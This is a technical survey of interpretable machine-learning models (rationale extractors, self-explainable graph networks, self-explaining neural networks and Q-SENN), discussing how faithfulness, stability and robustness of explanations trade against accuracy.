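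More data will not remove this restriction, and the accuracy lost depends on how often birds of different species share the same scores. In return, the reader is guaranteed that anything that affected the label did so through the scores, which the SENN formula doesn't guarantee. This guarantee is useful only if the scores carry no more information than their names suggest and the designers have not added a path that bypasses them.

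### Text models that predict from selected words

One could also restrict the input itself, by letting a model predict from only a small part of it. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a model for beer reviews. A network called the generator reads the whole review and selects some of the words. A second network, the encoder, receives only the selected words, called the rationale, and predicts the star rating. Writing zₜ = 1 if the generator selects word t and zₜ = 0 if it does not, training minimises the average of

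(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The λ₁ term favours short rationales and the λ₂ term favours unbroken phrases. The training data contain no marked rationales, so the generator has to learn from the ratings alone which words to select.

An encoder that read the full text had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on ratings scaled from 0 to 1, a typical error of about half a star out of five. Lei and colleagues varied λ₁ and λ₂, as a fair comparison requires, and plotted the error against the share of text selected. With only a few words selected, the error came close to the full-text figure. The selected words also seemed relevant to the aspect of the beer being rated. Annotators had marked which sentences discussed which aspect, and the share of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect was 96% for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate.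 For a model that weighted words by attention, the shares were 81%, 88% and 65%.

In a second experiment, on finding similar questions in the AskUbuntu forum, the best rationale model had a mean average precision of 55.6 on the test set, against 53.0 for a model that read only the full body of each question. (The measure is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top of the list.) The rationale model's higher score may simply reflect its access to the titles, since it could also select words from them, and titles alone scored 60.0.

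*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) aimed to match full-text performance using only a subset of the words, and reached lower error on the beer reviews than Lei and colleagues' method. Its main change was an easier-to-train way of selecting words. Both models predict only from the selected words, so at least part of the earlier model's error came from the difficulty of training it rather than from this restriction.

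The generator reads the entire review, so it can predict the rating itself and signal it to the encoder through its choice of words. It might select "yellow" in good reviews and "dark-brown" in bad ones, and the encoder could learn this code even if neither word had any bearing on the reviewer's opinion. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) found signs of this. Lei and colleagues' model tended to select colour words when rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words were penalised. Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so a colour word is nearly always available as a signal. The 96% precision figure doesn't rule this out, because a colour word from a sentence about appearance counts as correct.

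*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the generator for leaving that network with nothing useful, which makes a one-word code a poor strategy. The new model was more accurate than Lei and colleagues' and chose more meaningful rationales, so preventing such codes did not reduce accuracy relative to the model that could use them. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by using rationales at all would still require a comparison with the full-text model, which was 82.3% accurate on this task. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out, even a good rationale shows which words the model used but not how it used them, because the encoder is itself a complex network.

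### Graph networks that predict from a subgraph

Much of the recent theory on this problem concerns graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a graph by repeatedly passing information between neighbouring nodes. A self-explainable GNN works like Lei and colleagues' model, with an extractor that selects a subgraph and a classifier that predicts from it.

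In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) compared three self-explainable designs (GISST, GSAT and SMGNN) with GIN, a standard GNN without explanations. The first three datasets in the table contain molecules, Graph-SST2 contains sentences labelled by sentiment, and MNIST75sp contains handwritten digits divided into patches.

| Dataset (measure) | GIN | GISST | GSAT | SMGNN |
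|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (F1) | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| MUTAG (accuracy) | 81 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| BBBP (AUC) | 68 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Graph-SST2 (accuracy) | 88 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| MNIST75sp (accuracy) | 92 | 91 | 94 | 92 |

The self-explainable models lose two or three points on three datasets and almost none on the other two. Scores varied by one to three points between runs, so some of these gaps may be noise. If the gaps are real, they are small compared with the benefit of knowing which part of the graph produced the prediction.

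The subgraph a model gives as its explanation may not show which nodes determined the prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs made of red and blue nodes, where the task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise. The classifier then predicts the answer from the selected node's colour. Accuracy is 100% and the classifier sees only the explanation, yet the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

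The paper proves that several designs, GSAT and SMGNN among them, can reach the lowest possible loss in this way whenever every graph contains a suitable irrelevant node for each class. In sentences, punctuation can play this part, and in images, background pixels can. The proof shows that such solutions exist, not that training will find them. To see whether it does, Azzolin and colleagues trained the models normally, with settings that favoured small explanations:

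- SMGNN reached 98.9% on the coloured-node task while highlighting green and violet nodes.
- On the digits, SMGNN reached 86.8% and highlighted background pixels, whereas GSAT reached 94.7% and highlighted the digit.
- On sentences, a model called DIR had an accuracy of 84.3% when it kept 60% of the nodes and 82.5% when it kept 10%.

In the DIR result, shrinking the explanations to a sixth of their size lowered accuracy by only about two points. But the model kept most of its accuracy by encoding the label in the small explanations, which often consisted of punctuation and common function words.

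To detect such cases, the same team keeps the explanation fixed, adds back random parts of the remaining graph, and rejects the explanation if any of these variants changes the prediction. The test rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations of digits but only 2.4% of GSAT's. It can wrongly reject a good explanation if a variant is so unusual that this alone changes the prediction. It can also miss bad explanations. It rejected none of GSAT's explanations of sentences, because GSAT had selected the entire sentence every time and left nothing to add back.

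### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the model's output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters it, and strictly faithful if both conditions hold.

An ordinary GNN is injective if it gives different inputs different internal representations. Deleting any edge then changes the output at least slightly, so a strictly sufficient explanation cannot leave anything out. The only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph when the task is to label a graph, or everything within L steps of the node when the task is to label a single node, where L is the number of layers. Neither explanation depends on the learned weights, so an untrained network would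 have the same explanations as a trained one.

A short, strictly faithful explanation is therefore possible only for a model that ignores most of its input. Self-explainable GNNs can in principle do this, in which case faithfulness restricts their predictions. Whether the restriction reduces accuracy depends on the task. If a molecule's label depends on whether it contains a certain ring of atoms, the ring is a good explanation and a model can safely ignore the rest. But some labels depend on the whole graph. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin et al.) compares the rule "some edge exists" with the rule "every node has an edge". For a graph that satisfies both, the smallest subgraph that preserves either label is a single edge, so a reader who sees that edge cannot tell which rule the model follows. An explanation that guarantees the second label needs enough edges to reach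 every node, so it grows with the graph.

Current designs are also less faithful than their architectures suggest. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found problems with both the models and the measures of faithfulness. According to Azzolin and colleagues, the classifiers in that study seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations. One reason is that many extractors only reduce the weight of irrelevant edges instead of removing them, so information from the rest of the graph still reaches the classifier.

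*Reconsidering Faithfulness* tests several repairs and reports accuracy alongside a faithfulness score from 0 to 100, which combines sufficiency and necessity. Setting the weights of irrelevant edges to exactly zero raised the accuracy of a model called RAGE on a molecule dataset from 82% to 84% and its faithfulness from 33 to 46. The same repair lowered GSAT's accuracy on a synthetic dataset called Motif2 from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24. GSAT's accuracy on the training data also fell to about 50%, so training had failed. Because of that failure, and because faithfulness fell too, the 39-point drop in accuracy is not evidence of a tradeoff between accuracy and faithfulness.

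Better evidence that faithfulness may reduce accuracy comes from graphs unlike those in the training data. On such graphs from Motif2, making GSAT's final step pool information only from the selected subgraph raised its faithfulness from 58 to 60 and lowered its accuracy from 75% to 59%. Azzolin and colleagues consider such a drop natural when the extractor selects the wrong subgraph, because a model that follows a bad explanation more closely will make more mistakes. However, the faithfulness gain is within the variation between runs, so it is uncertain how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in faithfulness.

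### Criteria that rank explanations differently

All of these comparisons assume an agreed measure of faithfulness, and there isn't one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders:

- Infidelity measures the error when one uses the relevance scores to predict how the output will change as the input changes.
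- Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the selected features remain. A small fall is good.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the selected features are removed. A large fall is good.

An invented review reads, "Smells wonderful. A bit flat, but I didn't mind." A model gives it a 0.80 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.78 for "smells wonderful" alone and 0.60 for the review without that phrase. For "but I didn't mind", the corresponding probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50. "Smells wonderful" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only that phrase lowers the probability by 0.02, compared with 0.20 for "but I didn't mind". By comprehensiveness, "but I didn't mind" is better, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.30, compared with 0.20 for "smells wonderful".

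Suppose one model has 85% accuracy and another has 83%. The more accurate model's explanations typically score better on comprehensiveness, while the other model's score better on sufficiency. A researcher who measures only sufficiency will report that faithfulness lowers accuracy by two percentage points. A researcher who measures only comprehensiveness will find that the more accurate model is also more faithful, and may conclude that there is no trade-off.

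*Reconsidering Faithfulness* reports results close to this. The table shows the accuracy of three subgraph-selecting models on unfamiliar Motif2 graphs and their sufficiency under two tests, rescaled so that higher is better. Both tests delete random edges outside the explanation, and the first may also replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph.

| Model | Accuracy | Sufficiency, with replacement | Sufficiency, deletion only |
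|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85% | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 75% | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 46% | 85 | 86 |

With replacement, the least accurate model has the most faithful explanations, but with deletion only, the most accurate model does. Neither ranking is reliable, because the gaps between LECI and CIGA are smaller than the variation between runs. Still, if a paper reported only one column, the choice of column would determine whether there appeared to be a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness.

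Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors, because no one can check an explanation's accuracy until it is clear what the explanation claims. A list of selected words could mean that these words were enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depended on them. Which claim matters depends on the use. A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons, and these must describe factors that the lender actually scored. An applicant who wants to know what to improve needs the factors on which the refusal depended. A factor can score perfectly on sufficiency even if the applicant would have been refused without it. A model tuned for sufficiency could therefore lose accuracy and still give this applicant the wrong reasons.

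## Stability of the coefficients: the penalty in self-explaining neural networks

The SENN formula can reproduce any black box, so how much accuracy a SENN loses depends mainly on what training adds to the formula. The most important addition is a penalty for relevance coefficients that change much between similar inputs. Its effect on accuracy is hard to predict, because a low penalty does not always mean stable coefficients.

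### How to measure stability

Suppose a SENN gives a defendant a coefficient of 2 for prior offences, and the defendant scores 0.5 on that feature. The defendant may want to know how much lower the risk score would be with a feature value of 0.4. If the coefficient stays at 2, the answer is 0.2. If the coefficient drops to 1, the feature's contribution falls by 0.6, from 1.0 to 0.4, so the displayed coefficient was misleading.

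*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a general version of this point for explanations that consist of the model's gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input feature. If all one knows about a function is an upper limit on its slopes, its gradient at one point is not informative. The gradient becomes informative if one also knows that it changes slowly nearby.

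Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define stability by comparing changes in the coefficients with changes in the concepts. The coefficients θ are locally difference-bounded by the concepts h if, for every input x₀, there are a distance δ > 0 and a constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In other words, near x₀ the coefficients change at most L times as much as the concept scores do. The comparison is with concepts, not pixels, because the model should behave like a linear function of its concepts. L and δ may differ from one input to another. A single limit for all inputs could be too strict, and only neighbouring inputs need similar explanations.

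The definition sets no upper limit on L. When the concepts are the raw features, every smooth θ satisfies it, however steep, so the size of L matters more than its existence. But when the concepts are learned, the definition requires two neighbouring images with identical concept scores to have identical coefficients, because the right-hand side is then zero.

To put a number on stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search the neighbourhood of each input for the worst case:

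L̂(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

If two defendants differ only in prior offences, by 0.1, and the coefficient on that feature is 2 for one and 1.4 for the other, the ratio for the pair is 0.6/0.1 = 6. A lower ratio means more stable coefficients. For data with yes-or-no columns, where small changes make no sense, the search covers only pairs that occur in the dataset.

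Subhash and colleagues compare this ratio with a simpler measure, the largest change in the explanation within a fixed radius. The simpler measure can stay low despite a sudden jump if the jump is small, but the ratio grows without limit because two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together. However, this means that a single jump determines the ratio even if the explanation changes smoothly everywhere else. Subhash and colleagues also warn that a strict limit on the ratio makes explanations insensitive to all small changes in the input, including those that change the prediction, for which a reader would want a different explanation.

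The ratio also depends on the scale of the concepts. Multiplying every concept score by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves all predictions and contributions unchanged but reduces the ratio by a factor of 100. Raw features have a fixed scale, so this matters mostly for learned concepts.

By this measure, SENNs were far more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other post-hoc methods in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests. The search for bad pairs was more thorough for SENNs because it could follow gradients, while for LIME it was limited to 40 tries per input. A weaker search tends to miss the worst pairs, which makes a method look more stable than it is. The unequal search therefore does not explain the SENNs' advantage, although differences in scale between the methods' scores could explain some of it.

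### Deriving the penalty

Training does not use the ratio directly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive a substitute in four steps:

1. Suppose the coefficients were constants. The output f would then depend on the input only through the concept scores z = h(x), and each coefficient would be the slope of f with respect to its concept, so θ = ∇_z f.
2. By the chain rule, the slope of f with respect to the input is ∇ₓf = (∇_z f)ᵀ J_h. Here J_h, the Jacobian of h, is the table of slopes of every concept with respect to every input feature.
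3. The real coefficients vary, but near each input they should act like constants. Putting θ(x) in place of ∇_z f gives the condition ∇ₓf(x) ≈ θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x), and a computer can calculate every term in it.
4. The penalty is the amount by which the condition fails: L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖.

The full training loss is

L_y(f(x), y) + λ L_θ(f) + ξ L_h(x, x̂).

L_y is the classification loss. L_h applies when the network learns its own concepts, and it penalises differences between the input x and a reconstruction x̂ that the network builds from the concept scores. The weights λ and ξ set the strength of the two penalties.

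Either penalty could reduce accuracy. A conference reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper suspected that the reconstruction term would cause more difficulty than the coefficients. That is plausible, because concepts used to reproduce the whole image must store details irrelevant to the label. The published accuracy results vary only λ, so they do not show how much the reconstruction term reduces accuracy.

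### Zero penalty without stability

The product rule makes it easier to see what the penalty restricts. Since f = Σᵢ θᵢhᵢ, its gradient is

∇f = Σᵢ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σᵢ hᵢ∇θᵢ.

The first sum is exactly θᵀJ_h, which the penalty subtracts. What remains is

L_θ = ‖Σᵢ hᵢ(x) ∇θᵢ(x)‖.

The penalty therefore multiplies each coefficient's rate of change by its concept's score, adds up the results, and takes the length of the total.

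With one input feature and h(x) = x, the penalty is |x θ′(x)|. If it is zero everywhere and θ is smooth, θ must be constant, and the model is a straight line through the origin. To represent f(x) = x², a SENN needs θ(x) = x. At x = 3, the displayed coefficient is 3, the true slope is 6, and the penalty is the difference, 3. A large λ pushes the model towards a straight line, which lowers accuracy if the true relationship is curved.

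However, the result changes if the model also has a constant term θ₀ that may vary with the input. The penalty is then |θ₀′(x) + xθ′(x)|, and the model can represent x² with θ(x) = 2x and θ₀(x) = −x². At x = 3 this gives 6 × 3 − 9 = 9, as it should. The coefficient now equals the true slope everywhere, so the penalty is zero everywhere. Yet the coefficient changes twice as fast as in the version with a penalty of 3. (A column with the same value for every case has the same effect as a varying θ₀.)

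The penalty can miss jumps in the coefficients when the model is not smooth. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network without added constants, called biases, divides the input space into regions and is linear in each, with f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx. It can therefore be written as a SENN whose coefficients are its gradient. These coefficients are constant within each region, so the penalty is zero except on the boundaries, where the coefficients jump.

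Suppose a risk score is the larger of two feature values, one for prior offences and one for youth. A small ReLU network without biases can compute this exactly. A defendant with 0.50 for priors and 0.49 for youth gets coefficients of 1 and 0, while a defendant with 0.49 and 0.50 gets 0 and 1. Both have a risk score of 0.50, but one score is explained only by prior offences and the other only by youth. The stability ratio for this pair is 100, and it grows without limit for pairs closer to the boundary. Yet the penalty is zero for both defendants, and the network loses no accuracy.

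In practice, a second neural network computes the coefficients. Its output is continuous but can still change very steeply in a narrow strip between regions. Training evaluates the penalty only at the training examples, few of which may fall in that strip.

The penalty is thus better seen as a test of whether the coefficients match the model's local slope. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) likewise describes SENNs as optimising stability only indirectly, on the assumption that the explanation is close to the model's tangent at each point. Both a straight line that fits the data badly and an accurate ReLU network with unstable explanations can have a low penalty. Only experiments that measure stability separately from the penalty can show which of these training tends to produce.

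### Accuracy in the original experiments

On the MNIST digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's SENN reached 99.11% accuracy with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest penalty they used. Accuracy at all other settings fell in between, including 99.03% for the model used for the paper's example explanations. The loss of 0.4 points raised the number of errors on the 10,000 test images from 89 to about 130, an increase of nearly half. The gap is almost three times the standard error from the choice of test images, so it is probably real, although the paper does not report how much accuracy varies between training runs.

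A much weaker penalty may be enough to make explanations noticeably more stable. In the paper's example, slightly altered copies of the same digit received highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations without a penalty, and more consistent ones with λ = 0.0002. If that example is typical, a penalty this weak achieves much of the gain in stability on MNIST while lowering accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. But the example is weak evidence for this because it includes only a few digits.

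Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran fuller sweeps on the COMPAS data and a breast cancer dataset, plotting accuracy and stability against λ. They describe "a natural tradeoff" between the two, but were surprised that the penalty often raised accuracy. They attribute this to reduced overfitting. That is plausible for the breast cancer data, which cover only a few hundred patients, but a matched baseline with another standard method of reducing overfitting might have gained as much.

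The other accuracy figures lack a suitable baseline. The paper compares the SENN's 82.02% on COMPAS only with logistic regression, so we can't tell how much accuracy, if any, the SENN loses relative to an ordinary neural network. The labels in this experiment are the company's risk scores, not later arrests. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also removed defendants whose label contradicted a large majority of otherwise identical cases, which makes the task easier for any model.

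On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the SENN reached 78.56% accuracy. The paper calls this on par with regularised models of the same size but gives no accuracy figure for any such model. It reports only that performance was competitive on a set of smaller benchmarks from the UCI repository.

All three conference reviewers had raised this problem before publication and asked for better evidence of accuracy. One recommended rejection, pointing out that the submission reported only an error rate below 3% on MNIST, which was not competitive. The published paper gives precise figures for MNIST that are much better than that bound. It still lacks the comparison that would show any loss of accuracy on CIFAR10, the harder image task.

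The same reviewer argued that the coefficient network merely moves the uninterpretable part of the model, and that the stability condition makes the model readable only in a very small region around each input. This is correct about the coefficients. A heavier penalty could widen the region, but it would also make the model more linear.

In an example from COMPAS, the paper compares two defendants who differ only in whether the data record them as African American. Their explanations differ markedly without the penalty and become consistent when it is applied. This consistency is an improvement if the model treats the two defendants alike, but if their predictions differ, similar explanations would conceal the reason.

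### Attempts to reproduce the results

Elbaghdadi, Hussain and two other graduate students in Amsterdam rebuilt the model from its description in the paper because they believed that the public code contained a major bug. In their blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, they report test accuracies similar to the original ones. The code repository for *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* lists 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. As in the original study, accuracy fell as λ increased, but the students found the drop to be "significantly larger".

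Neither the post nor the repository's summary gives the size of the drop, so the replication casts doubt on the original estimate without providing a better one. The results could also disagree because λ is scaled differently, for instance if one program averages the penalty over pixels or classes and the other sums it. The students caution against concluding that the original results are invalid.

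The students also found that explanations that made sense were hard to find, and that the ones they found were not representative. This is more damaging to the model than their other finding. If it is typical, a heavy penalty gives up accuracy to stabilise explanations that few readers could use. The students blamed the learned concepts and proposed a variant with disentangled concepts.

In *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a second student team (Günther, Höhn and Schnuck) trained SENNs on MNIST and CIFAR10 with λ between 0.0001 and 1. At λ = 0.001 their SENN reached 98.89% accuracy on MNIST. In both this post and their earlier one, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, they compared the SENN with their own variants at each penalty weight and found similar accuracies, but they did not compare it with an unpenalised network.

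All three implementations therefore reach about 99% on MNIST with some setting of the penalty. It remains uncertain how quickly accuracy falls under a heavy penalty, and whether a light one would reduce accuracy as little on a difficult task. MNIST is too easy to test the latter.

### Penalising coefficient changes directly

Later researchers have often kept the original loss. *C-SENN* (2022) keeps the stability penalty but changes how the network learns its concepts. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) use SENNs in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, and restrict their method to problems with few input features.

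Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, replace the penalty with a more direct one. Their model predicts several time series from their own past values, and its coefficients show which series help to predict which others. If Ψₜ is the set of coefficients at time t, the new penalty is the average of

‖Ψₜ₊₁ − Ψₜ‖²

over the training data. Changes in different coefficients cannot cancel out in this expression, as they can in the SENN penalty. The coefficients also cannot jump between consecutive time steps without adding to it.

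Marcinkevičs and Vogt point out that when the penalty term equals zero, the coefficients are constant over time and the model is linear on the training data. A completely stable model therefore loses anything nonlinear in the series. Their experiments test how well the model recovers known relationships between simulated variables, and it does about as well as several strong neural-network methods. They do not measure how much this loss reduces forecasting accuracy.

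### Making the coefficients constant

Constant coefficients make a model linear in its concepts. This restricts the model severely when the concepts are raw measurements, but may hardly restrict it when a deep network computes them. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) take advantage of this in *Q-SENN* by giving every input the same coefficients and dropping the stability penalty, which takes a lot of computation on large image datasets.

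Q-SENN starts from an ordinary trained image network and selects 50 of its internal features to serve as concepts. It then fits a final layer that connects each class to about five of them on average. Each connection has the weight +α or −α, with the same α throughout, and all other weights are zero, so a feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all. Q-SENN then fixes this layer and trains the rest of the network further so that the features adapt to it. It fits the layer and trains the rest of the network several times in alternation.

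The table compares accuracies for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, averaged over five training runs. The middle column gives the accuracy after fitting a final layer that uses at most five features per class, without changing the network's features.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Sparse final layer only | Q-SENN | Accuracy cost of Q-SENN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 86.7% | 77.7% | 85.9% | 0.8 |
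| FGVC-Aircraft | 92.0% | 89.9% | 92.1% | −0.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.5% | 89.1% | 92.9% | 0.6 |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 58.0% | 74.3% | 1.8 |

These are good results, and the comparison is much closer to a matched one than any in the original SENN paper. The true accuracy loss may be somewhat larger, for two reasons. The Q-SENN starts as a fully trained ordinary network and then gets several more rounds of training than the baseline. ResNet-50 is also the most favourable of the three backbones on CUB, where the loss is 1.8 points with Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121.

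An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends in a linear layer with fixed weights. If we call its 2,048 internal features concepts, it is already a SENN with constant coefficients and a perfect stability ratio of zero. An ordinary image classifier therefore has perfectly stable coefficients without losing any accuracy. Q-SENN loses accuracy because it replaces thousands of features with 50 and uses only about five per class, so the last column does not measure the accuracy lost to stability.

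Norrenbrock and colleagues' own experiments support this reading. Accuracy rises when they allow more features in total and, to a lesser degree, more features per class. Restricting the weights to +α, −α or zero does not seem to reduce accuracy, since the model scores 85.9% on CUB with this restriction and 85.4% without it.

In the middle column of the table, where the features are left unchanged, the short explanation lowers accuracy by 9 points on CUB and 18 on ImageNet. Further training recovers most of that loss by changing the features to suit the simple final layer. The concepts of a Q-SENN therefore contain the complexity that a SENN puts in its varying coefficients, and the explanation is only as good as those concepts.

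The concepts have no names after training, so Norrenbrock and colleagues assign them using CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. To check the names, they used human annotations to rank CUB's 312 attributes by how closely each follows a given feature. The attribute assigned with CLIP ranked 43rd on average, which is much better than the rank of about 157th expected by chance but too low to make the name a reliable description. Some features may respond to something that CUB's annotators did not record, in which case no attribute would fit well. The team did not test whether people understand the explanations, and acknowledges that such experiments are necessary.

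Q-SENN can also be more accurate than its baseline. In TravelingBirds, a version of CUB, each species appears against a typical background in the training images but not in the test images. Q-SENN scores 67.3% on this dataset, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The advantage depends heavily on the backbone. With Inception-v3, Q-SENN scores 50.5% and the baseline 47.9%.

The same approach has continued to improve. *QPM* (2025) chooses the features and their assignment to classes by solving an optimisation problem exactly, and reports a smaller accuracy gap to black boxes. Its successor, *CHiQPM* (2025), has the highest accuracy among the interpretable models in its comparison.

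### Stable coefficients with unstable concepts

An explanation in a SENN consists of concept scores and coefficients, but the penalty and the stability ratio concern only the coefficients. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this by searching for small changes to an image that would change the concepts as much as possible without changing the predicted label.

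For a SENN with 12 concepts trained on MNIST, they took an image of a 9 and a target image of another digit, such as a 2. An algorithm then adjusted the pixels of the 9 to minimise

‖h(x*) − h(x_target)‖ + λ L_y(f(x*), y),

where x* is the altered image. (This λ is a setting of the attack and has nothing to do with the stability penalty.) The first term pulls the concept scores towards those of the 2, and the second keeps the prediction at 9. The attack succeeded: the altered image still looked like a 9 and the model still labelled it a 9, but its concept scores resembled those of a 2.

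The attack also worked across the test set. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between each unaltered image's concept scores and those of the nearest other image of the same digit. After the attack, the distance between an image's scores and those of an image of a different digit was typically smaller than this.

The coefficients hardly moved during these attacks, which surprised Zheng and colleagues. The penalty may therefore have worked as intended and still failed to keep the explanation stable. The stability ratio divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so it can even improve under such an attack. If the coefficients change by 0.1 while the concepts change by 0.01, the ratio is 10. If the concepts change by 1 instead, the ratio falls to 0.1, although the explanation as a whole has changed far more.

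PrototypeDL, an earlier prototype network, is the clearest case. Its concepts are the distances between an image and 15 learned prototypes, each viewable as a picture of a digit. Its coefficients are constants, so its stability ratio is zero for every input, the best possible score. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. After the attack, that distance was 1.12, and the closest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94. The model still predicted a 2, so a user who looked at the closest prototype would conclude that the model had labelled the image a 2 because it resembled a 0.

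These attacks were deliberate and strong. They could change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Ordinary noise would rarely have such an effect, but the stability ratio measures the worst case, so it is fair to judge a model with a perfect ratio by its worst case. The same weakness could affect Q-SENN, whose coefficients are also constant and whose training has no term for the stability of its concepts.

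Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies: adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images, and requiring the concepts themselves to be stable. Günther and colleagues tried the second. They penalized the gradient of the concept scores and also trained the network to give similar concepts to images of the same digit and dissimilar concepts to images of different digits. After this training, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 rarely brought an image's concepts close to those of another digit.

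Accuracy on MNIST was 99.03%, compared with 98.89% for their ordinary SENN. The difference is 14 test images and could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. Because the team changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the gradient penalty contributed. Giving all images of a digit similar concept scores may also have made the concepts less useful. If every 4 has nearly the same scores, they are stable because they encode the label, and they cannot explain what in the image made it a 4.

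## Robust explanations and robust predictions

A prediction is robust if small changes to the input leave it unchanged. Many papers also call a stable explanation robust. Zheng and colleagues' attacks on a SENN changed the concept scores but not the label, so a model can have robust predictions and unstable explanations. Making predictions robust usually lowers accuracy, so if stable explanations required robust predictions, they would usually lower accuracy too.

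### One property without the other

A linear classifier has perfectly stable explanations because its weights are the same for every image, but its predictions can still be fragile. Suppose it takes 1,000 pixels as input, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering all the others by 0.01 changes the score by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5. Nobody would notice this change to the image, but it could easily flip the label.

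The opposite case occurs in a model with one input, x, and the output 0.7 + 0.01 sin(1000x). The output stays between 0.69 and 0.71, so the label never changes. But the slope swings between 10 and −10 whenever x moves by about 0.003. An explanation based on the slope would show x strongly raising the score for one input and strongly lowering it for an almost identical one.

### When stability is free

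In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the robustness of a model determines how stable its explanations are. A robust model therefore has stable explanations without a separate step to stabilize them. They support the theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four backbones.

Explanations based on removing features show why robust predictions could plausibly lead to robust explanations. Let the relevance of feature i be f(x) − f(x without i), and suppose f never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If x moves by a distance d, each term changes by at most Ld, so the relevance changes by at most 2Ld. SHAP averages many such differences, so the same limit applies to it if it always replaces missing features with the same fixed values.

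Explanations based on gradients need a stricter kind of robustness, because the wavy model above has a robust output and an unstable slope. Fredrikson, Mardziel and Datta (2020) accordingly place the condition on the gradient, which must itself change slowly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x). Between two inputs x and x′, its gradient changes by at most

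max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖,

where H″ is the curvature of the function H. A robust label alone puts no limit on that curvature. "For free" also leaves out the cost of making the model robust in the first place.

### Smoothing a model that is not robust

For a model that lacks robustness, Tan and Tian prove that composing it with a kernel gives strictly more stable explanations. With a Gaussian kernel, this means replacing the output at x by an average over nearby inputs:

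f_σ(x) = average of f(x + ε), where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ.

SmoothGrad, a popular post-hoc method, averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of an image. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, so SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of f_σ. Smoothing stabilises this gradient no matter how jagged f is. If f has one input and its outputs lie between 0 and 1, the slope of f_σ can change by at most about 0.48/σ² per unit of input, so doubling σ cuts the limit to a quarter.

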